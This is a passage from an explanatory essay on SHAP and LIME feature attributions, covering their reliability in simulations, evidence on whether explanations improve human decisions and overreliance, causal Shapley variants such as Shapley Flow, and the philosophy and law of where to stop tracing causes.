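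They then tested whether the inference works. Since nobody knows the true relationships in real business data, they simulated 81 datasets from formulas of their own. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and varied in how many curved effects and interactions they included and how strongly one pair of features was correlated. For each dataset, they searched through several types of model and explained the most accurate one. They scored the explanations in two ways:

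- **Direction:** when a feature changes, does its SHAP value move the same way as the true outcome? For LIME, the question is whether the sign of its weight matches the true direction.
- **Strength:** do the features rank in the same order as when the same method explains the true formula instead of the model?

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, the rank correlation for SHAP's ordering of the features fell to about 0.5, and LIME's directions were right only about half the time, no better than chance. A researcher with real data would have no true formula to compare with, and couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether theirs was one of the bad cases.

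The test of strength is easier than it sounds, because the true ranking also comes from SHAP or LIME. It checks whether the model has learned the right pattern, but not whether either method defines importance correctly. The simulations were also favourable because, apart from a little noise, the outcome depended only on recorded features, and at most two of those were correlated. Real data often have many correlated features and unrecorded causes, like the aggressive care in the asthma example.

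### Accuracy and agreement between models

We can't learn much about the world from a model that predicts badly. Higher accuracy helped in a separate test by Wang and colleagues, who trained models with accuracies from 70% to 90%. SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.10 with each gain of five percentage points in accuracy.

But a model's accuracy isn't enough to make its explanations reliable. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations less reliable, though curved effects and interactions also had some influence.

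The obvious remedies achieved little. Increasing SHAP's background sample from 500 rows to 2,000 made no significant difference, which is what one would expect if the problem lies in the model rather than in sampling noise. The evidence on averaging is contradictory. According to the main text, averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved the directions, but according to the appendix, it made them significantly worse. Averaging LIME over random seeds improved the rankings in both accounts, but the directions improved in the main text and got worse in the appendix. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the study gives no good reason to trust an averaged direction more than a single one.

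Checking whether the models agree on their feature rankings is more promising. The more similar the ten models' rankings were, the closer SHAP's ranking came to the true one, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets, compared with 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02. A researcher can train several good models and be suspicious of a ranking that changes from one to the next. The check works much less well for directions, where the correlations were only 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. It also can't detect an error that all the models share, such as one from a missing variable.

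Statistical theory can help with the narrower problem of estimating the average size of a feature's attribution across a population. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) shows that simply averaging estimated SHAP values is unreliable, because small errors in the individual values carry over into the average. Its method subtracts correction terms that cancel the largest part of this error. This is useful for judging how much an average might vary from sample to sample, but even a precise estimate of an average SHAP value does not show what would happen if someone changed the feature.

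Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might predict whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. A lender could do the same. If SHAP ranks payment history first, the lender has reason to test whether helping people pay on time makes them more likely to repay later loans.

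## Do SHAP and LIME help people make better decisions?

SHAP and LIME can help people find faults in a model, especially people who know which features should matter. There is much less evidence that they improve individual decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. In experiments with various kinds of explanation, people who saw the model's advice with an explanation decided, on average, only slightly better than people who saw the advice alone. Studies also measure whether people like the explanation and whether they follow the model more often. These outcomes are easy to confuse with better decisions, but both can occur without them.

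### LIME's first experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in 2016. In two of their three experiments, they used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts.

In the first experiment, participants had to choose the better of two classifiers. One was the original, which relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers had trained the other after removing many of the misleading words by hand. On held-out newsgroup messages, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original was right only 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%, so anyone who relied on the usual test, accuracy on held-out messages, would have chosen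 the worse classifier.

Each participant saw both classifiers' explanations for about six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. Participants were good at choosing the better classifier, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method of finding influential words. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. All of them saw explanations, so we don't know how well they would have done without them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data and still didn't notice the problem.

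The second experiment asked people to repair the worse classifier. Ten participants each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it without the words each participant had marked. They repeated this process twice, showing each new classifier to five more people, and ended with 250 classifiers. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants did not know those pages existed.

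In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
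| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group answered them a second time without explanations. Some of the change may therefore have come from thinking about the photographs for longer, or from guessing why the researchers were asking again.

The fault in the newsgroup data was real, however. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realising that the classifiers wouldn't work on other text. Removing the message headers, where words like "Posting" appeared, wasn't enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. LIME can also help people detect data leakage, which occurs when the training data contain a clue that will be missing or meaningless in real use.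 Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. This is hard to notice in the raw data but easy to notice if "patient ID" appears in an explanation.

In all these cases, readers already knew that the feature shouldn't matter.

### Data scientists looking for subtler faults

Professionals did worse when the faults were less obvious. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had prepared questions about six common problems, most of which they had built into the data. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, even though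 any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One of the problems imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, and the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's on age, concluded "All's good!" and reported the highest possible confidence. They matched because the model had learned the error from the data. SHAP had described the model correctly, and the user took the match as a sign that the data were sound.

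In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important features carried the names of the most important ones and vice versa. This group was less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts, but found the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. SHAP users made more mistakes reading their charts than GAM users and found the task more demanding, though the two groups were looking at different models.

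Kaur and colleagues found that experts can misread SHAP and trust it too much. Because their study had no group without a tool, it can't show whether the experts would have found fewer faults without SHAP.

### Whether people like the explanations

Much of the medical evidence is clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model's prediction about a heartbeat, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. A language model helped write the reports, so the cardiologists may have liked the text more than the SHAP values. The survey also didn't test whether the reports improved their diagnoses. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports favourable ratings of SHAP from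 five clinicians, but warns against treating these as evidence of clinical benefit.

Regular use at work is better evidence of interest in explanations than a questionnaire, but neither shows that people understand them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. Satisfied nurses may simply have been more willing to look, and the study didn't test their understanding of the explanations.

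*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians didn't understand SHAP values well enough without an added verbal explanation. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most clinicians thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. Eight of them wanted to combine it with other types of explanation, such as one showing how a change in the patient's data would alter the prediction.

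*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared health professionals' reactions to a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. Most already had a positive view of the output alone.

### Following the model more often

Suppose a loan officer and a model each predict whether 100 applicants will repay. The officer alone gets 70 right, and the model gets 80 right. They disagree on 30 applicants, and the model is right on 20 of those and the officer on 10. The officer's final accuracy depends on whose prediction the officer follows for each of these 30.

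| When they disagree, the officer follows the model | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 70 |
| Half the time | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 75 |
| 80% of the time | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 78 |
| Always | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
| Only when the model is right | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 90 |

If a SHAP chart leads the officer to follow the model 80% of the time instead of half the time, accuracy rises from 75 to 78. But the officer is no better at recognising the model's mistakes, and now accepts eight of them instead of five. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. If the model were less accurate than the officer, following it more often would make the decisions worse. To do better than the model alone, the officer must accept its advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

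Accuracy figures alone can hide how much people defer to an AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. Every type of explanation improved their accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive.

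### When the model is wrong

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) measured how people respond to correct and incorrect AI advice. For each of 15 university students, 283 participants predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

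A participant might correctly predict that a student will drop out, while the AI predicts that the student will graduate and a text lists the features that support its prediction. The text may accurately describe the AI's reasons, but the prediction is still wrong. If the participant switches to the AI's prediction, the student misses out on support.

Participants switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 48% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. People with no AI experience who read text explanations had almost none, switching 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong and 76.7% when it was right. Text explanations worked better for people with AI experience, who switched 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

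Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one, but they would have scored about 73% by copying the AI every time.

Many participants barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. Participants had little reason to read that one closely, because it accompanied the easiest of the 15 cases and the AI agreed with their first choice. They generally spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. People are therefore less likely to study an explanation when they and the model have made the same mistake, which is when they most need to notice a problem.

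The study can't show exactly how much SHAP itself contributed. The bar charts and texts used SHAP values from a real model, but the groups that saw highlights or no explanation took part in an earlier round with a simulated AI. Differences between those groups and the ones that saw bar charts or texts may come partly from the change of system.

Wrong advice can also mislead people when it comes without an explanation. In the tutoring tasks of *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants who received wrong suggestions made more wrong decisions than those who worked without AI, whether or not the suggestions were explained. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on overreliance. Experts were misled somewhat less often. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

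A plausible explanation can make decisions worse. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a doctor might follow flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. The doctor feels they understand the model, although its workings are far too complex to grasp.

But accepting wrong advice isn't always a bad decision. Jessica Hullman gives the example of someone who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than they are and follows its advice, which turns out to be wrong. Most studies would count this as overreliance, even though following the AI was the best choice given what the person knew. The loan officer in the table who always follows the model accepts all ten of its mistakes, but still does better than one who follows it half the time. A high rate of accepted mistakes is strong evidence of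 poor judgment only if people could have recognised the mistakes.

### The effect on accuracy

The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with an explanation performed better than people given no help, but this gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they performed only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

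Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples of similar cases, and explanations that show what would change the prediction. The analysis doesn't isolate SHAP or LIME, but it gives no reason to expect attributions to do better than other kinds of explanation.

In a recent experiment, most of the gain from written explanations came from people following correct advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

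Results are more encouraging for some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. When the task was to detect deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. The paper estimates that people who made the best possible use of the information could improve by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. Explanations may be more useful for texts because readers can check them against the text itself, whereas a loan officer who sees that income counted for 12 points has no similar way to check whether it should have.

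Most of this evidence concerns simple choices between a few fixed answers, often made by people recruited online who had nothing at stake. Studies of professionals tend to be small and to ask for opinions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, for example, compared SHAP with two alternatives by asking 10 clinicians for their opinions, and acknowledges that its findings may not apply to other specialties or settings. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, say that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is poorly understood.

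The evidence for SHAP and LIME is more favourable when people use them to find faults in models than when they use them to make decisions, partly because finding faults is easier. A developer can look through many explanations without time pressure, and one suspicious feature is enough to justify a closer check. A loan officer has to decide whether to trust the model on each applicant, and a sensible-looking list of features doesn't rule out a mistake. A lender could test whether SHAP helps with this by taking past loans with known outcomes and showing some officers only the model's score and others the score with a SHAP chart. It should analyse the cases the model got wrong separately, since an overall gain could come entirely from officers deferring to the model.

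## Should credit go to a model's inputs or to what caused them?

Both answers can be correct. Crediting the inputs explains what the trained formula did with them, while crediting their causes also explains how the inputs came about. The analyst chooses the boundary between the model and its inputs, and the credit depends on that choice. Shapley Flow shows the results for every possible boundary in a single diagram, but someone must supply a causal graph for it and decide which variables the graph contains.

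### One score, three attributions

Suppose that the lender simplifies its formula to

score = 20 + 60B

As before, A stands for a steady job and B for a clean payment record. The lender still records the job, but the formula doesn't use it. Suppose people with a steady job always pay on time and people without one always miss payments, so B equals A. The causal graph is job → record → score. The baseline is a person with neither, who scores 20. The applicant has both and scores 80, so there are 60 points to divide.

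The answer depends on v(S), the score when only the features in S are known.

| Known features | v(S) in interventional SHAP | v(S) in causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Job only | 20 | 80 |
| Record only | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Interventional SHAP changes the entry for the job and leaves the record at its baseline value, so the job adds nothing, whether it comes first or second. The job gets 0 credit and the record gets 60.

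Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the job in the world instead, and let the consequences follow. Their value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where "do" means setting a variable from outside, not just observing it. Giving the baseline person a job also gives them a clean record, so the score rises to 80. If the job joins first, it gets all 60 points and the record adds nothing. If the record joins first, it gets all 60 and the job adds nothing. The averages are 30 and 30.

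Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the rule that interchangeable features get equal shares. They average only over orders that add causes before their effects. The only such order here is the job and then the record. Once we know the applicant has a job, we expect a clean record and a score of 80, so the job gets 60 and the record gets 0.

Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse order, in which effects join before causes. That would give the record 60 and the job 0. Even if everyone agrees on the graph, the user still has to choose whether to favour the remote cause or the immediate one.

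### The same data with different arrows

Conditional SHAP also gives 30 and 30 in this case, but it uses only the correlation between the job and the record. It would give the same answer if the record affected the job, perhaps because employers check payment records before hiring, or if neither caused the other and good health led to both. The table shows the points for the job and then for the record.

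| Causal structure | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job causes record | 0, 60 | 30, 30 | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Record causes job | 0, 60 | 30, 30 | 0, 60 | 0, 60 |
| Health causes both | 0, 60 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 60 |

The pattern follows a comparison Heskes and colleagues made for linear models. The lender's data would be the same in all three rows. In the last row, the asymmetric values credit the job with 30 points, although giving someone a job would change neither their record nor their score. This happens because Frye and colleagues use ordinary conditional expectations, and neither feature comes first in the graph.

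A real example shows why someone might want the causal version. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and explained its predictions for two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Interventional SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values mostly credited the season, while the causal values credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, though they leave it to later studies to test whether users agree.

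The asymmetric version can reveal features that influence a model's predictions only indirectly, through other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They added age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small attribution in ordinary SHAP but the largest in the asymmetric version, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

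The reverse order is useful for questions about discrimination. In simulated college admissions, Frye and colleagues added the choice of department before gender. Gender then got no credit when it affected admission only through the choice of department. It did get credit in a second dataset, where men also benefited from unrecorded referrals.

### The explanation boundary

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) trace these disagreements to the explanation boundary, which they define as a cut that divides the causal graph into two parts, D and F. D contains every variable with no incoming arrows, F contains the model's output, and no arrow runs from F back to D. Everything in F counts as the model, and the arrows that cross the cut are its inputs.

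The simplified loan case has two possible boundaries:

- **Between the record and the score.** The model is the lender's formula, 20 + 60B, and the record gets all 60 points.
- **Between the job and the record.** The model also includes the process by which a job leads to a clean record. Together they amount to 20 + 60A, and the job gets all 60 points.

Each attribution is exactly right for its own model. The causal values of 30 and 30 are the average of the two.

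Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and the rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet. The model receives all four features but uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly. With the boundary next to the model, the season gets no credit, although a change of season would affect the prediction. Moving the boundary to just after the season gives the season all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also affect the prediction.

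On this view, the dispute over whether SHAP should be true to the model or to the data is partly about which model to explain.

### Credit on arrows

Shapley Flow does not require choosing one boundary, because it credits the arrows of the graph instead of its variables. For example, if the job still determines the record, then under the lender's original formula, 20 + 10A + 30B + 20AB, the job affects the score both directly and through the record.

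The algorithm passes the applicant's values along one route at a time. It credits the change in the score to every arrow on that route, then averages over the possible orders. The direct route adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, which averages to 20. The route through the record adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, which averages to 40.

| Arrow | Credit |
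|---|---|
| job → score | 20 |
| job → record | 40 |
| record → score | 40 |

The three credits add up to 100, but no boundary crosses all three arrows. A boundary next to the formula crosses the two arrows into the score, which carry 20 points from the job and 40 from the record. These are the interventional SHAP values for the same baseline. A boundary just after the job crosses the two arrows that leave it, which carry 60 points in total. That total is the job's asymmetric value. Readers can find the answer for either boundary by adding the credits on the arrows that cross it.

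This works because the boundary-consistency axiom requires an arrow to have the same credit under every boundary it crosses. The arrow from the job to the score crosses both boundaries and carries 20 points each time. Without the axiom, adding detail about the model's inner workings to the graph could change the credit for earlier causes, even though the model's behavior hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues proved that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies both this axiom and Shapley's original requirements, adapted to arrows and excluding the one about interchangeable players.

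Wang and colleagues also tried Shapley Flow on a model that used 18 measurements to predict the risk of death, with data from a US health survey of 9,932 people. In one example, they compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old.

| Method | Attribution for age |
|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | +0.10 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +0.16 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.26 |

Shapley Flow showed that age also affected the prediction through blood pressure, an effect that interventional SHAP leaves out of age's share. The value in the last row is negative because the 40-year-old had little magnesium in their blood, and people with so little are older on average. If the magnesium level is added first, the expected age is above 40, so learning the true age lowers the predicted risk. The negative value does not mean that being five years older protects people.

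Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that Shapley Flow lets credit originate only at variables without incoming arrows. A payment record that depends partly on the job and partly on the applicant's habits would seem only to pass on the job's credit. The objection is correct for a graph that leaves out the habits. In the health survey, however, Wang and colleagues gave each variable an extra source for everything else that affected it.

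Sun and colleagues' alternative, DAG-SHAP, also credits arrows and gives each variable the total for its outgoing arrows. In their main comparison, X₂ is the sum of X₁ and a part of its own, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, with a baseline of zeros, causal Shapley values are 0.75 and 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5. But this reversed ranking depends on an inconsistent baseline. The calculation starts X₂'s own part at 0, switches it to its average of 0.5 once X₁ is set, and credits X₁ with the increase. If that part stays at 0 until X₂ is set, causal Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5, and DAG-SHAP gives 1 to each variable, so it no longer ranks X₁ first, though it still separates what X₂ adds from what comes from X₁.

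### Crediting only what a variable adds

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, base their method on this separation. Suppose a late train A delays train B, which then delays train C. Train B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay B added to what it inherited from A, rather than the time C would have saved if B had arrived on schedule.

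To calculate this, they write each variable as

X_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j)

where PA_j stands for its direct causes in the graph and N_j, called noise, for everything else that affects it. They then express the outcome in terms of the noise alone and use Shapley's rule to divide its uncertainty, such as its variance, among the noise terms. The result explains why scores vary across applicants, not why one applicant scored 80.

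In the simplified loan case, whether an applicant has a job completely determines the record, so the record adds nothing of its own. If half the applicants have jobs, the variance of the score is 900, and the job gets credit for all of it.

With less perfect data, the answer depends on how the analyst describes the noise. Of the 100 past applicants in the discussion of conditional SHAP, 20 had a job or a clean record but not both. The simplified formula, 20 + 60B, still gives the 100 applicants' scores a variance of 900. Two explanations of how the applicants' records came about fit these numbers equally well.

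| How the record comes about | Job's share of the variance | Record's share |
|---|---|---|
| For a random fifth of people, something reverses the job's usual effect | 68% | 32% |
| A fifth always pay on time, a fifth never do, and the rest do so only if they have a job | 48% | 52% |

In the first account, knowing only whether people have a job reduces the variance by 324, from 900 to 576. If we already know whose effect is reversed, learning whether they have a job removes all 900. The job's contribution is the average of 324 and 900, which is 612, or 68% of the variance. In the second account, the two reductions are 324 and 540, so the job's contribution is 432, or 48%.

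The graph, the data and the formula are the same in both rows, but the main contributor changes. Janzing and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the chosen equations, and defend this with the example of an encrypted message. Without the key, the encrypted text shows no statistical relation to the original, yet the original clearly contributed to it. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help a lender who cannot find out which account is true.

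### What the user still has to decide

With intrinsic contributions, the division of credit between near and remote causes still depends on which causes the graph includes. The method gives credit to the variable where the variation arose, but a variable can inherit variation only from causes that are in the graph. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with three authors who write a document one after another. If the graph leaves out the first author, the second gets credit for both of their sections.

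The same thing happens in the loan case if we add the local economy and assume, for simplicity, that everyone has a steady job when the economy is good and nobody does when it is bad.

| Method | Graph starts at the job | Graph starts at the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | Record 60 | Record 60 |
| Causal Shapley values | Job 30, record 30 | Economy 20, job 20, record 20 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Job 60 | Economy 60 |
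| Intrinsic contributions | Job, all the variance | Economy, all the variance |

Adding the economy to the graph doesn't change the credits from interventional SHAP, because its boundary is next to the formula. Shapley Flow is also usefully stable, because the old arrows keep their 60 points and the new arrow from the economy to the job gets 60 as well. But that arrow appears only if someone decides to include the economy, and someone would then have to decide whether to include the economy's own causes.

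Users also decide which variables to include between the first cause and the score. In the health survey, Wang and colleagues added a general variable called "blood pressure", without any new measurement, as a cause of the two measured pressures, systolic and diastolic. For the 40-year-old in the example, interventional SHAP gave the two measurements −0.05 and −0.04. The asymmetric values gave both measurements zero and the new variable −0.14.

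Crediting causes requires assumptions about which features cause which. Causal and asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial causal order, which is easier to supply than a full causal graph. According to *shapr* (2025), the paper on the R package of that name, users must specify this order themselves. For causal values, they must also say whether hidden common causes affect the features they leave unordered. Shapley Flow needs a full causal graph. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from their own limited knowledge of medicine and call it an oversimplification.

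A wrong arrow can change the result even if it represents no effect. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. If the features are independent and evenly split, each gets 0.25 for a prediction of 1. If the user says the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, while the causal values don't change.

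In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues tested how much the graph affects the attributions on the census data. They compared Frye and colleagues' simple order with a more detailed graph of the same 12 features, whose extra arrows ChatGPT had suggested, and the attributions changed noticeably. Adding or deleting a single arrow usually shifted the attributions by less than 5% overall, but a few arrows shifted them much more. A lender can therefore check one arrow at a time to find the ones an expert should review. The test didn't add or remove any features, so it doesn't show how much a missing cause would matter.

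Even similar graphs can lead to different conclusions. Wang and colleagues analyzed the census data with a graph much like Frye and colleagues', but they used a different type of model and a single person as the baseline. Their asymmetric attribution for sex, averaged over 1,000 people, rounded to zero, whereas Frye and colleagues had found that sex had the largest attribution.

Tests of newer methods often assume that the causal graph is known. The main benchmark in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses the true equations that generated its data, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) works from a known graph. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it can't show how well they would work with a lender's best guess at the graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which uses statistical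 tests of independence to place the arrows. The user then doesn't have to draw them, but the algorithm can only connect the variables it receives, so the local economy will get no credit if the lender's table has no column for it.

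## Why is the stopping point of a causal trace left to human judgment?

Knowing what caused what doesn't tell people where to stop a causal trace, so they have to choose. The loan applicant's score depends on a clean payment record, a steady job, the local economy and interest rates, and all four are causes in the same sense. Which one to stop at depends on what someone wants to know, what they already know and what they will do with the answer. Investigators can still stop in the wrong place for a given purpose, and people have died as a result.

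### The argument in steps

1. Causes have causes of their own, as in the loan applicant's case.
2. Every event also has many necessary conditions. The applicant's score needed a working computer, a power supply and a lender in business, so the trace branches at each step.
3. All of these pass the usual test for a cause, that changing them would have changed the score, however remote or ordinary they may be.
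4. The test therefore can't tell anyone which cause to name as the root cause.
5. People do stop, however, and usually without much thought. They must be relying on something besides the causal facts, namely the question, the audience and the purpose.

The first step doesn't require an endless causal chain. If the universe had a beginning, or if nothing causes a particular radioactive atom to decay when it does, then some chains end on their own. But nobody wants a credit score explained all the way back to the beginning of the universe, so such endpoints are useless for deciding where to stop tracing.

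The third step is more open to dispute, but the facts still rule out many possible causes. If the applicant's parents had paid the bills all along, the job would not be a cause of the clean record. *What Explains Causal Selection* (Woodward, 2026) gives a standard example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The simple test fails here because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet everyone agrees that her throw was the cause. Woodward cites experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the first object to strike almost the highest possible rating and the other one zero, regardless of how often each was usually involved. So people don't treat whether something is a cause as a matter of taste. They use judgment afterwards, when they have several real causes and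 want to name only one or two.

Philosophers call this choice causal selection. It includes choosing between conditions that occur together, such as a lit match and dry leaves, and choosing between earlier and later links in a chain. Most of the literature covers the first kind, but a rule for where to stop tracing has to cover both.

### Capricious or systematic?

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the total cause of an event is the whole set of conditions necessary for it. According to Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Mill called the habit of naming just one of these conditions "capricious", and thought speakers leave out the others largely because listeners will take them for granted. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory defines causation by what would have happened without the cause, said he had nothing to say about such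 "invidious discrimination" between causes.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tend to stop tracing causes at an abnormal condition or a voluntary human act. We say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, because air normally contains oxygen. We would mention it if the fire started in factory machinery that is normally kept free of oxygen. Similarly, we trace a death back through the poison to the poisoner, but usually not to the causes of the poisoner's decision.

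What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India, a peasant may name the drought as the cause, while an international food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. The two can agree on every fact, but the peasant regards the government's conduct as normal, while the authority thinks a government should expect droughts.

The Swedish philosopher Germund Hesslow explained this dependence in the 1980s by arguing that causal explanations always involve a comparison. To explain why something has a property is to explain why it differs from other things that lack it, so the cause must also differ between them. Franklin-Hall describes an example from the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters, in which the same fruit fly's red eyes have different explanations depending on which flies it is compared with. A gene explains the red eyes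 if the other flies differ only in that gene, while temperature explains them if the other flies have the same genes but were raised at a different temperature.

The same reasoning can shorten or lengthen a trace. Consider three comparisons for the loan applicant:

- **A neighbour without a job who has missed payments.** The local economy is the same for both, so it can't explain why their scores differ. The trace can end at the job.
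- **A similar worker in a town where the main employer has closed.** Now the economy differs, and it is a good place to end.
- **The same applicant at another lender.** The job, the record and the economy are all the same, so the trace has to go back through the lender's model instead.

SHAP's attributions depend on the baseline for the same reason. A comparison can still leave more than one answer, because the neighbour differs from the applicant in both job and record, and either could be the answer. People also often ask "why?" without saying what comparison they have in mind. Schweder argues that the comparison then depends on what the person asking and the person answering both believe, so we have to consider their whole exchange and not just the event.

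### The legal cut-off

Courts can't leave the matter open, because they have to decide who pays. In 1924, guards of the Long Island Railroad helped a man with a package onto a moving train. The package, which contained fireworks, fell and exploded, and heavy scales further along the platform toppled over and injured Helen Palsgraf. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), New York's highest court ruled against Palsgraf by four votes to three. The majority avoided deciding how far to trace causes by holding that the railroad had no duty of care towards Palsgraf, since the guards could not have foreseen a danger to someone standing so far away.

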